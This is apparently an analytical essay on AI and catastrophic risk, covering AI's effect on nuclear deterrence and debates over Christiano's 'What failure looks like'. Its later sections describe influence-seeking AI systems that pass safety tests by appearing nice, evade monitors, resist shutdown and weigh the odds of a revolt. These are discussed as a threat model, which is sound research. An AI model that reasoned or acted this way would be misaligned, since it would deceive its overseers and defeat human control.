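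An attacker would need several of these abilities at once to carry out a disarming strike. According to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, which AI Frontiers and the Foundation for American Innovation both published, the attacker must prevent the victim from firing back while the missiles are in flight, find every submarine and destroy them all within minutes, and do the same to the mobile launchers that Russia and China can disperse. The article argues that a large lead in AI could endanger deterrence, but it describes a successful disarming strike as nearly impossible today.

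Submarines are the hardest part, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that they are still safe. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, published in *International Security*, Sanchez examined quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics. He found a real improvement only in the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, and he called it incremental. In his view, none of these technologies is a meaningful near-term threat to missile submarines that can survive an attack now. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concludes that physics, for now, keeps the seas far from transparent.

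Small improvements in finding targets help an attacker little if it has to find all of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has an independent 80 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all ten is about 11 percent. Raising the figure for each submarine to 85 percent increases the total to only about 20 percent, and raising it to 95 percent increases the total to about 60 percent. A single discovery that exposed the whole fleet would change this calculation, because the submarines' chances would no longer be independent. Nobody has shown that such a discovery is close, but AI may speed up the research that could produce it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that governments generally take a very long time to modify strategic defence systems, so an adversary using AI might find weaknesses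 faster than governments could fix them. Constant innovation might keep retaliation possible, but it would risk a destabilizing arms race.

Missiles on land are easier to find than those on submarines. According to *AI and ISR*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a moderately sized constellation of radar satellites could plausibly give near-continuous coverage of most areas where a state might deploy mobile missiles. A state that relies on mobile missiles therefore has more reason to worry than one with a large submarine fleet, which fits Bostrom's remark about smaller arsenals.

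However, a government acts on what it believes, and it may wrongly believe that its weapons are exposed. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that a state might become less confident that it could retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably locate its submarines. China already seems to have some of this fear. Stanciuc (2026), in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, reports from a New York Times review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies that Chinese military researchers worry AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two of them, at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

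These studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers fear, but they do not show how far China's leaders share those fears or whether American AI can do what the researchers describe. China's response also differs from the one in the first-strike calculation. The country has spread out its forces, test-launched a long-range missile from a submarine in July 2026 and built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Stanciuc reports these steps alongside the worries about AI, but that does not prove that AI caused them. Each step makes a first strike against China riskier, so fear can lead a country to protect its weapons instead of using them. But new silos may look threatening to Washington, for the reason Bostrom gave. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has around 1,800 deployed.

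A Cold War episode also suggests that being able to locate an enemy's submarines is not enough to start a war. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who said that the United States could at one time identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. If he was right, part of the Soviet deterrent was far less secure than most strategists believed, but the United States did not attack. The Soviet Union had other nuclear forces, and American leaders may have had little reason to expect a strike.

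AI could also raise *q* by making events harder to interpret. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), security experts from the two countries warned in September 2026 that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or launch a cyber operation. Either government could then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Speed is also the danger in Critch's 2021 story of a "flash war". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that the superpowers took decades to develop procedures for managing nuclear risk, and nothing comparable exists for AI more advanced than people.

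On this evidence, AI has not yet made it safe to launch a first strike against a country with a good submarine fleet. But it has given at least one nuclear power new reasons for fear, which could matter in a crisis even if the technology works less well than expected.

### The race itself as a Type-2a danger

AI could also be a Type-2a technology without affecting nuclear weapons. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not, but Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project's leaders would have done if they had found a 1 percent chance of it and needed ten more years to be certain. They would have wanted everyone to wait but feared that Hitler would not. Bostrom counts this as Type-2a because the leaders would have had an incentive to risk devastation that none of them wanted.

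He says in a footnote that a race to build superintelligent machines could be a real case of this kind. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone willing to take greater risks. Here the danger of holding back is that the rival wins, which may be harder to prevent than a missile attack.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) turns this contrast into a model. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike succeeds, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* a further loss that the attacker suffers either way. The strike is worthwhile only if the gain from success exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. With *D* at 100 and *I* at 5, the gain must exceed 950 if the chance of success is 10 percent, but only about 17 if it is 90 percent. A credible threat of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe.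 The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, has no such deterrent. It argues that whoever first builds an AGI that obeys them will dominate the loser in every domain, so the loser cannot strike back, and one side's decision to wait does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

That conclusion assumes a great deal about the winner. A loser with nuclear submarines could still retaliate unless the winner's AI had also found them, and submarines are currently hard to find at sea. The claim that waiting makes no difference is also doubtful. Bostrom answers a similar excuse, that someone else will develop a technology anyway, by pointing out that developers would be wasting their time if their work did not make the invention arrive any sooner. Even a month's delay could matter in some scenarios, for example by giving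 others time to prepare defences.

### Objections to strong global governance

Bostrom does not claim to have shown that the world should adopt his remedies. He discusses their disadvantages only briefly because he thinks readers already know them, but he does name several. Surveillance could protect despots and stifle unpopular beliefs. A world government would create a single point of failure, and if a harmful ideology captured it, there might be nobody left to show that there was a better way.

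In a blog post of 16 November 2018, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) called this argument in the working paper too quick. He argued that if Bostrom looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the far future, someone should also look for unfamiliar dangers. He cited the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law" against this method, and worried that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly. He also doubted that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage, since he had seen no data series that showed it. This doubt is a fair challenge to Type-1, but it does not affect Type-2, where the danger comes from states with enormous arsenals or from the combined effect of millions of harmless-looking choices.

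Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, went further and argued that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and could even increase it. He also thought that broad, fast technological progress could make a black ball less likely. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy replied that critics often overstate what Bostrom claims. The commenter is right about the passage at issue, where Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions. The paper leaves open whether the benefits of surveillance outweigh its harms.

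Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis more seriously but was still extremely reluctant to accept Bostrom's solution. He proposed an alternative, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear even if the world stays semi-anarchic. He wrote that Bostrom's hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way because it concerns every technology that people might ever invent, and because a technology's destructiveness depends on the defences around it. He suspected that there were other solutions, and wanted to explore "provably beneficial surveillance", a system with strong guarantees that it would detect catastrophic threats and leave people at least as free as they are now. He did not know how to build it. He also suggested taxing the harms AI companies cause, which addresses Type-2b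 more directly because it would change the incentive without surveillance of individuals, but countries would still have to agree to impose the tax.

Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular danger is visible, because agreement takes too long. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and the world spent well over 10 trillion dollars on nuclear arms, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that countries did deal successfully with damage to the ozone layer.

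For Type-2a, the transition to the necessary governance may be the most dangerous part. Bostrom says that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could supply that governance by becoming dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a "strategic monopoly" of this sort as leaving other states subject to the winner's will. Rivals would see this coming and have a reason to attack before they lost the ability to resist.

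## Why refusing to use proxy-optimizing AI is said to be ruinous

In the first half of *What failure looks like*, a country that refuses to use such AI can lose its standing without being attacked. Rivals that let AI systems run companies, police forces and much of government grow so much faster that the country soon matters little beside them. Christiano uses this prospect to explain why people would keep relying on AI that pursues the wrong goals, even after many of them sensed that something had gone wrong.

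### How measurable goals take over

Christiano begins with the example of persuading a voter, Bob, to choose Alice. A persuader can try different messages and keep the ones that work, or can model Bob's behaviour and search for actions that will win his vote. Helping Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants is much harder. No quick result shows whether the advice was good, so the adviser has to understand why it should be. Machine learning therefore helps far more with persuading Bob than with advising him.

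Institutions then adopt these systems to increase what they already measure. Proxies such as profit and reported crime work fairly well at first, but later stop reflecting what they were meant to measure. Christiano expects that profit will eventually come mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police systems would hide their failures, suppress complaints and coerce citizens. Shareholders who tried to use their money to improve the world would depend on advisers who manipulated them into thinking they had succeeded.

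For a while people repair the damage by choosing better proxies and banning the worst abuses. As the economy grows more complicated, nobody can work out the right repairs by reasoning alone, so people have to search for them by trial and error too, which requires something to measure. For example, a government that trained an AI inspector to catch deceptive companies would have to score its performance. If the score were based on consumer complaints, the inspector could do well by making people less likely to complain. Eventually, in Christiano's account, millions of systems pursuing simple goals work against any large reform, and people can no longer change the direction of their society.

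American police forces have produced a mild version of the crime example without AI. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, describes CompStat, a system for tracking crime and police activity whose figures influenced officers' promotion and pay. Many officers responded by under-reporting crime. One year, New York's reported crime rate was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was only about 40 percent. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are rough at best, but if they are right, half of the apparent improvement was false. Police forces also introduced other successful measures at the same time, so he thinks it plausible that pressure to meet the targets left cities less safe than they would have been without CompStat, even though crime fell. People eventually caught the officers who tampered with the figures, but Clarke worries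 that an AI system doing the same would be harder to catch.

### Where competition enters

None of these steps needs competition. A government with no rivals could put AI in charge of policing, and its crime figures could still stop reflecting actual crime. Competition helps to explain why measurable goals spread so widely. Christiano made this clearer in January 2021, in an exchange under a critical post by the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (Ngo, 2021). He wrote that organisations with easily measured goals tend to be more successful, and so come to control a growing share of resources. He thought this would happen without any increase in competition, because machine learning increases the advantage of having a measurable goal.

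This explanation fits profit better than reported crime. A company that refuses to use a profitable system may lose customers and investors to one that uses it, whereas a police force rarely has a competitor. In Clarke's example, a police chief who stopped using a cheap but racially biased program for predicting crime would probably see reported crime rise, which would hurt the chief's career. That pressure comes from superiors and budgets, as some of the pressure at Uber did, and the people who impose it could remove it without a rival's agreement. Rohin Shah commented that the case may not even illustrate a bad incentive, because he was not sure that people would, on reflection, give up the program if doing so meant more crime and higher costs.

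Christiano's main reason why nobody stops is competition between states. He allows that some states may "really put on the brakes", but says they will "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". He gives no figures or cases to support this. He also expects people to be confused about whether the world is going wrong. He says they really will be getting richer for a while, well-informed people will disagree, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that it has gone wrong.

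Clarke lists several other obstacles to stopping. The owners of profitable systems may lobby against limits. A society that has closed its medical and law schools because AI does the work may be unable to manage without AI. The systems may resist, since any attempt to replace them would lower their scores. Shah thought that dependence and resistance explained more than competition did. If he is right, rivals who waited too long could be unable to stop even if they all agreed to.

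Christiano did not think restraint was hopeless. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, recorded in August 2019, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, and called this "kind of a random number". It was not higher partly because people might decline to build systems that would destroy everything they value, which he thought more likely the clearer the evidence of danger was. Part I describes a world where the evidence stays unclear, so a government would have to accept a large, certain loss to avoid a harm that its own experts disputed.

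### What falling behind requires

The sentence about braking states is true only if states that adopt AI grow much faster than those that refuse, their extra output gives them power over the states that refuse, and the rival states have failed to agree to hold back together.

How much a state loses by refusing depends heavily on the growth gap. If it grows at a yearly rate *g* and its rival at a rate *r*, then after *t* years its size relative to the rival is ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))<sup>*t*</sup> times what it was at the start. A state growing 3 percent a year against a rival growing 5 percent keeps a little over 82 percent of its relative size after ten years, which is a real decline but hardly ruinous. If the rival instead grows 19 percent a year, roughly the rate at which output doubles in four years, the state keeps about 24 percent. If the rival grows 30 percent, it keeps only about 10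 percent.

Refusal is therefore ruinous within a decade only if AI makes economies grow many times faster than they do now. Christiano told Ngo that he thought a massive acceleration in growth was quite likely, and that the story would reasonably sound very different to anyone who did not.

The harm also depends on how long the refusal lasts. A state that holds back for one year while its rival grows 30 percent, then matches its rival's growth, permanently keeps about 79 percent of its former relative size. If it waits three years, it keeps about half. It might recover some of the loss by copying what its rival spent more to learn. A short pause to test a system therefore sets a state back much less than a permanent ban.

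A state that refuses proxy-optimizing AI can still use other AI, so how far it falls behind depends on the best system it is willing to use. If safer systems allowed annual growth of 25 percent while the dangerous ones allowed 30, the cautious state would keep about 68 percent of its relative size after ten years instead of 10 percent. This helps to explain why Christiano told AI Impacts that competitiveness was a key requirement for his research. He wanted aligned AI that could do as well as unaligned AI, so that a state would lose little by refusing the unaligned kind. Part I is about a world in which researchers have not managed this.

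The growth figures may also be wrong. In the same sentence, Christiano says that looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the whole system is optimizing for. If a rival reported growth of 30 percent but really grew by 10 percent, the cautious state would still have about 52 percent of its former relative size after ten years, not the 10 percent implied by official statistics. Its leaders might give in anyway if they believed the statistics. Military strength is harder to fake than growth, at least once a war begins.

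Even a real gap in output does not necessarily lead to a gap in power. If the cautious state's economy grows 3 percent a year, it is about a third larger after ten years, so its people are not poorer than before. They suffer from relative decline only if the rival uses its wealth to coerce them or to outbid them for things they need. A state with missile submarines that nobody can find may be able to deter an attack by a much richer state.

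Ngo made a related point about military strength. He thought it would probably depend on a few pivotal technologies, which a state could develop without large changes to the rest of society. A government could then use AI to design weapons and still keep it out of courts, police stations and parliament. Christiano writes as if a state either restrains its use of AI everywhere or not at all. His claim is therefore less convincing for policing and legislation, where it is hard to see why restraint would slow growth very much. It is strongest for companies, because they produce most of the output that pays for everything else.

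Finally, the claim concerns a state that slows down while others do not. If every rival grew at 3 percent, their relative sizes would stay the same, and none would have to fear the others' growth. Christiano gives a reason why unilateral restraint would fail, but not why a joint halt would. To explain why nobody stops, he also has to assume that the rivals are poor at coordinating, and he doesn't argue for that in Part I.

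### Evidence on those who adopt late

Clarke's post uses two historical cases to support the idea that refusing a technology can be disastrous. One is that of the Māori, who in 1769 were the only people in New Zealand. When British traders offered guns and metal tools for land, each tribe had good reason to accept, and in the Musket Wars that followed, tribes without guns suffered terribly. But trading also ruined the tribes collectively, though more slowly. The British bought more than 30 percent of the country in 1848 for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money, and later took more through broken agreements, confiscation and war.

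All three conditions held in New Zealand. Guns gave a large advantage, the advantage was military from the start, and no authority stood above the tribes. But the case concerns a weapon, so it supports Christiano's broader claim about a whole economy no better than it supports Ngo's view that a few technologies decide military contests.

Clarke's other case is the spread of farming. Early farmers may have been less healthy than hunter-gatherers, though researchers still argue about this. But they were far more numerous, and their greater political and military power let them displace the foragers around them. After some generations they could not go back to foraging, because it would not have fed so many people and they had probably lost some of the skills for it. This case is closer to Christiano's story because the advantage came from a general increase in output. However, farming took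 thousands of years to spread, and Christiano has something like a decade in mind.

Clarke calls such precedents far from decisive and suggests looking for cases where the same pressures did not lock anyone in. That would be a useful check, because a list of only the technologies that won out will exaggerate the danger of refusing them.

Data on companies today could test the effect of late adoption more directly, but they would be easy to misread. Well-managed companies may adopt AI sooner, and they would pull ahead of late adopters even if AI did nothing for them. New systems can also cost more than they earn at first, which would make early adopters look worse than they are. Even if late adopters clearly did worse, that would mainly show how much companies lose by going without useful software. No state has yet refused AI while its rivals' economies ran mostly on it, so the growth gap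 that Christiano's sentence depends on is still a forecast.

### Hanson's objection from agency failure

Robin Hanson, the economist who had criticized Bostrom's paper the year before, thought Christiano's fear conflicted with a large body of economic research. Economists call a person who is paid to do a job an agent, and the person who pays them the principal. Because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can often get away with doing less or keeping more. Economists call what the agent gains this way an agency rent.

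Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, read Part I as predicting that these losses would grow so large that people would end up far worse off for having hired AI. He found nothing in the research to support that. He thought it more natural to expect that people who get twice as much done also lose about twice as much to their agents, and so still come out ahead. Many economic models assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents in these models are typically modest. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old choosing people to manage a fortune or a kingdom, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with cleverer managers. He put the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI will be radically different.

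In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Carlier and Davidson reviewed that literature and asked Christiano whether his story needed enormous rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents, he argued, would make AI systems richer, and people would probably be richer too. But people would have a new competitor, and they care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

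If, for example, output rises tenfold and AI systems end up controlling 60 percent of it, people have four times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 100 percent to 40. Christiano compared this with the rise of China, which he said makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. The cautious state suffers the same kind of loss, since it also grows richer while its share shrinks.

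This reply answers Hanson, but it makes Part I less alarming than it first sounds. A world in which companies live by extortion and theft does not seem like one where people grow steadily better off, and Carlier and Davidson admit that Hanson's reading was reasonable without Christiano's clarification. They also report an objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who noted that society has relied on ever more proxies since the industrial revolution, and optimized them ever harder, while life has kept getting better.

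They also found other reasons not to rely on the economic research. After extensive searching, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Small changes to a model's assumptions could change its results greatly, and most models assume that courts can enforce contracts, which may not be true of very powerful AI. Hanson replied in the comments that critics can call any theory's models limited and sensitive to their assumptions. He added that he had never claimed the research was strong evidence against large rents, only that the burden of argument lay with Christiano. His reply is fair as far as rents are concerned, but research on what an agent gains from a job cannot show what the agent will later do with the money, which is mostly what worries Christiano.

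Carlier and Davidson point out that AI systems are easy to copy, so many near-identical systems might bid against one another for the same work, which would benefit people by keeping the systems' rents low. They had first written that agents would inevitably extract some rents. After Wei Dai, a commenter, questioned why rents should survive such competition, they changed this to say only that the research was consistent with it.

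Competition among the employers could have the opposite effect. In a footnote, the two authors suggest that a principal under enough pressure, perhaps in wartime, might gain on average by delegating to an AI system despite a significant risk of catastrophe, because much of the harm would fall on everyone else. They suspect that economic models would confirm this, but did not build one. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and it supports Christiano's conclusion better than any claim about rents does.

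### Ngo's doubts about the pressure

Ngo originally took Part I to be about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task and lack a general understanding of the world. He doubted that such systems could do what Christiano described. For example, to keep surveys from revealing the true crime rate, a police system would have to anticipate what researchers, journalists and politicians would do over months or years. A system that could do that would be intelligent enough to learn a vague goal such as "reduce crime" as people intend it.

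Christiano replied that the AI in Part I understands the world well, and that he had never meant narrow systems. He said that people, not the AI, rely on trial and error, because they do not understand the systems and can only select the ones that seem to perform best. An AI could also understand what people want without being motivated to provide it. Ngo said that this reading made him much more sympathetic to the argument.

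His doubts about competition do not depend on that misunderstanding. He thought the largest technology companies, with cash reserves in the hundreds of billions of dollars, could easily make less profitable choices. Finance, health care and education were already heavily regulated to prevent much smaller harms. He expected AI to create so much abundance that inefficient institutions could still get by, and he thought that innovation, which is hard to measure, drove the economy more than the pursuit of measured targets. He argued that a company chasing only revenue growth was more likely to go bankrupt than one seeking sustainable growth.

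Christiano answered that long-term survival and profit are also easy to measure, so a company can move from a crude target to a more sensible one and still be pursuing a proxy. This answers the objection about the bankrupt company but not the one about cash reserves. A rich company can choose to earn less for years, and a rich state can choose to grow more slowly, as long as the gap with rivals stays small. Spare wealth would not protect either for long against a rival growing ten times as fast.

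Ngo wrote that the United States did not seem very concerned about falling behind China. Christiano replied that this ranked quite high among American policy-makers' worries, especially in defence. Ngo also wrote that even a new cold war might not have the effect Christiano feared, because a government trying to raise national output would have more reason to stop companies from wasting people's time with addictive products. That seems plausible for products that make citizens less productive, but less so for harmful practices that help the country compete.

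The two also disagreed over how well people could check AI systems after release. Developers need feedback that is quick and easy to collect to train a system, but they can judge it later by slower, more laborious means, such as a careful study after a year of use. Ngo expected these later checks to reveal many failures, because the system would never have trained on them. Christiano expected developers to keep selecting systems that did well on the later checks, until systems were in effect optimized for those too. A system might then look good to human judges after a week and after a year, and still go wrong over a century.

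Ngo asked why people could not keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems once they had better ones. Christiano answered mainly by pointing to the speed of change. He found it quite plausible that the world would not invest heavily in these problems until 5 to 10 years before AI transformed everything, and that even a billion dollars a year might mostly pay for irrelevant work. Fast growth thus supports the argument of Part I because it makes refusing AI more damaging and leaves less time to repair it.

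### Whether the outcome would be existential

Some critics accept much of Part I but deny that the loss of influence it describes threatens humanity's survival. *What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk* (2024), a post on LessWrong, put the chance that either half of Christiano's essay would lead to an existential catastrophe at less than 0.1 percent. It assumes that each AI system would run perhaps less than 1 percent of the world and be far too weak to seize power alone, and that companies would introduce these systems years apart and with different goals. The post argues that if a company's AI began to use up too much of the world's oxygen, people would protest and sue, and there would be plenty of time to regulate it. It cites European rules on AI as evidence that governments will regulate despite competitive pressure.

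One commenter replied that this would work only early on, while people still controlled the media and the government. Later, AI systems would settle questions such as oxygen use among themselves, and human protests would matter only if some of the systems cared about them. Another commenter put the chance of extinction in such a world at about 90 percent, and compared it to how people have wiped out many animal species without planning to.

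The post answered that AI systems would hold one another in check. If an AI chief executive let a factory consume too much oxygen, an AI journalist would have a great story and an AI policy-maker would act on it. This helps only if the journalist and the policy-maker do their jobs as people intend, and Part I gives reasons to doubt that they would. A journalist trained to attract readers, for example, may cover a more popular story instead. After reading the comments, the post's author concluded that Christiano had been writing about more powerful AI than the post assumed. The author still thought the risk was small, but was no longer confident enough to put an upper limit on it.

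Clarke had already noted that Part I does not describe AI directly causing human extinction. To be an existential catastrophe on its own, it would have to leave people permanently stuck in a much worse future than they could have had, and he thought it an open question how bad that future would be. People might slowly die out, or live without real freedom in addictive virtual worlds. They might also live better than they do now but control only a small part of what humanity could have achieved, which he took to be roughly what Christiano had in mind. The 2024 post does not count a merely disappointing future as existential. The distinction matters to a government deciding whether to slow the use of AI, because it has to weigh a rapid loss of national power against a harm that may be anything from extinction to a smaller share of a much richer world.

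## How selection can spread influence-seeking systems

Part II of *What failure looks like* describes something much closer to an ordinary catastrophe than Part I does, with people losing control abruptly and being unable to get it back. It is about influence-seeking systems, which behave well only while doing so gains them power. Christiano thinks training could produce such systems unintentionally, for reasons that don't depend on the developer having a rival.

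### Why training might keep them

In machine learning, a policy is whatever inside a system determines what it does in each situation. Training tries a vast number of policies, keeps those that score well on some measure, changes them slightly and repeats. The score depends only on behaviour, so two policies that behave identically for different reasons get the same score.

One reader thought this part of the argument was circular, since training rewards a high score, not the pursuit of influence. Christiano replied with the example of a competent policy that wants paperclips in the very long run. It could work out that it needs a good score to get them, and so it would score well. Training would then keep the policy and its interest in paperclips, although nobody had rewarded that interest.

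To gain influence by scoring well in training, a policy must understand the world well enough to plan around that training. Christiano expects machine learning to produce such policies eventually, but says he does not know how often they would seek influence. He worries mainly because many different goals make influence useful, while the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. What reassures him most is that training changes policies gradually, so a policy might already do roughly what people want at a stage when any scheming would be too clumsy to earn a good score. Later, though, a policy that still misunderstood its goal slightly could improve its score either by understanding the goal better or by caring a little more about influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every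 time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

To show that influence-seeking is common, the argument from the variety of goals has to assume that training picks more or less evenly from all the policies that score well. Training doesn't do this, because it modifies policies gradually. Christiano himself later suggested comparing training to animal breeding. He thought that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, at least across the present range of human behaviour, and that careful breeding might keep working far beyond it.

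Christiano expects influence-seeking systems to be very hard to remove if they survive training. When people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Suppose that 10 percent of candidate systems seek influence and that 95 percent of the others pass a safety test. If only 20 percent of the influence-seekers pass, they make up about 2 percent of the systems that the developer accepts. If they have worked out what the test checks for and 99 percent pass, their share is slightly above 10 percent. The test has then failed to reduce their share, and the developer trusts the influence-seekers that passed more than before.

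Christiano calls efforts to suppress influence-seeking "immune systems" and says they work only while the suppressor understands more than the system it monitors. Once AI systems can outthink people, other AI systems have to do the monitoring. But those come from the same kind of training, so some of them may seek influence too.

### Rivalry among deployers and selection among policies

Christiano compares machine learning to competitive economies and natural ecosystems, which makes it easy to confuse two kinds of competition. Companies and states that deploy AI are rivals and feel competitive pressure, whereas policies in training compete only in the sense that training keeps those that score better. This selection would still happen if a world government ran the only AI laboratory on Earth.

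Competitive pressure on companies and selection among AI systems can overlap. When customers abandon one AI product for another, their choice hurts a company and helps determine which systems spread. Christiano says his concern is the same whether the trial and error happens inside a computer or through engineers who keep adjusting an automated company. But the remedies differ, because if all the leading companies agreed to slow down, they would relieve the pressure on one another, but training would still favour whatever scored well. The companies would have more time for testing, which helps only if their tests can distinguish a well-meaning system from one that is pretending.

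### When competition keeps them in check

In Part II, Christiano also presents competition as a protection, writing that influence-seeking patterns can come to dominate a large system "unless there is competition or a successful effort to suppress them". He says little about how competition would prevent this, but his examples of such patterns include companies obsessed with growth, and rivals for the same customers usually limit how far such a company can expand.

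Competition between AI systems works best as a check if some of them do what people want. A trustworthy auditing system could report that an automated company was hiding money, and people could act on the report while they still controlled the courts and the police. If all the systems seek influence, competition may stop any one of them from taking everything, but people's share of influence can still shrink.

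Competition over costs might also reduce influence-seeking. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the comments on *What failure looks like* that influence-seeking might take more computation than just doing the task. Developers who wanted cheap systems would then remove some influence-seeking without trying to. He did not know whether this would still work for much more capable systems.

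Richard Ngo objected more directly to Part II, arguing that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they have reason to police one another and prevent it. A simple calculation partly supports this. Suppose a system would have 10 units of influence after a successful revolt and none after a failed one. A system that has 2 units now would gain on average from revolting if its chance of success were above 20 percent, while one that has 8 units would need a chance above 80 percent.

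Wei Dai replied that the systems might expect people to organize and take back what they had lost. In the calculation, a system that has 8 units but expects to lose half if it waits would need only a 40 percent chance of success. Dai added that systems might seize human property during a catastrophe, or that frightened people might hand them more power to deal with it. He also doubted that the systems would need a firm agreement among themselves. In China's Warlord Era, many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time without such an agreement.

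Ngo thought the main question was whether enough systems could act together while others opposed them. He considered this difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. The influence-seekers would be in an assurance game of their own, where each should revolt only if it expects enough of the others to join. People are safer in this game if the systems cannot rely on one another.

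That protection is weaker if many of the systems are copies. Anthropic, a leading AI company, offers Claude Fable 5.2 to all users and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organisations it has approved. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Even if the companies that buy them are rivals, their AI systems could respond to the same situation in much the same way without communicating.

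### From useful service to collapse

In Christiano's account, influence-seeking systems at first make money for their owners, give sensible advice so that people consult them more, and try to make people happy. Companies and governments come to depend on them. Occasionally one fails badly. An automated company might disappear with its customers' money, or a police system might start seizing resources and resist when officials try to shut it down.

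People repair these failures and broadly understand the danger, but they cannot tell how large it is, and reducing it could be expensive. They may therefore wait for a clear warning before doing anything drastic. Christiano points out that if they handle small failures well, they may never get that warning, because no medium-sized failures would occur.

Eventually society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at once. The correlation matters more than how often each system fails. Suppose a country relies on 100 automated systems, each of which fails in 1 percent of weeks, and can cope with up to ten failures at a time. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than ten in a given week is less than one in 100 million. If all 100 systems fail in the same weeks, the chance is one in 100.

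Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because recovery would first become impossible then. A few systems go wrong in response to the shock and make it worse. Other systems then face conditions unlike anything in their training and fail too, while frightened people make mistakes. The influence-seekers now have more to gain from controlling what comes after the disaster than from continuing to cooperate. He also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order, find that the systems ignore it, and discover that their emergency response depends on the same systems.

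This account combines systems that break under strain with systems that turn against people because they benefit from doing so. A blackout caused only by breakdowns could be terrible, but people could rebuild afterwards. Christiano thinks his catastrophe differs because it leaves behind powerful influence-seeking systems that people probably cannot remove. His account therefore depends on the earlier claim about training, and evidence that automated systems are fragile is not enough to support it.

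Ngo returned to the essay later and found this passage too vague for him to know what to expect. He could not tell whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure before a failure became irreversible, or how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from dealing with them one at a time. He came to think the scenario was less likely.

Rivalry among deployers plays a different part at each stage:

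| Stage | Does it need rival deployers? | Could it happen in one laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Training keeps influence-seeking policies | No | Yes |
| Such systems pass safety tests | No, though rivalry can shorten the tests | Yes |
| People come to depend on them | No, though rivalry speeds this up and makes refusal costly | Yes, if AI runs the laboratory's research and security |
| People put off expensive reforms | No, though rivalry raises the price of reform | Yes |
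| A shock sets off the collapse | Only if the shock is a war or an attack by a rival | Yes, after an accident or a security breach |
| The systems stop cooperating | No | Yes |

This process doesn't strictly require more than one deployer, which fits Christiano's remark that in a fast takeoff the same basic problems would occur inside a single lab. In Part I, by contrast, his main reason why states cannot stop is the threat of falling behind rivals. Rivalry makes Part II more likely mostly by rushing people through the middle stages, when they could still test their systems properly or keep a way to manage without them.

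### Shulman's objection about military force

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, complained in the comments that Christiano's wording hid the role of force and could lead readers to think that no robot armies seize the world in these scenarios. He cited a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, which presented Part I as a story of human irrelevance and took "influence" in Part II to mean skill at persuading people. Shulman said that AI systems seeking more power would eventually control or create the decisive military forces, and would then take what people owned.

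Christiano agreed that Vox had misread him and that "influence", which he had meant to include control of the military, probably gives people the wrong idea. He also admitted that "lots of obvious destruction" was an understatement. But he did not want to make robot armies central to the story. He thought that people would lose control before machines could defeat a united humanity, since there are easier ways to fail than losing a clean war. He also thought that stressing such a war would make unity look like a solution when it would only buy time. Shulman answered that AI would control the means of force in either case, and that a writer should make clear both the final outcome and how the world reaches it.

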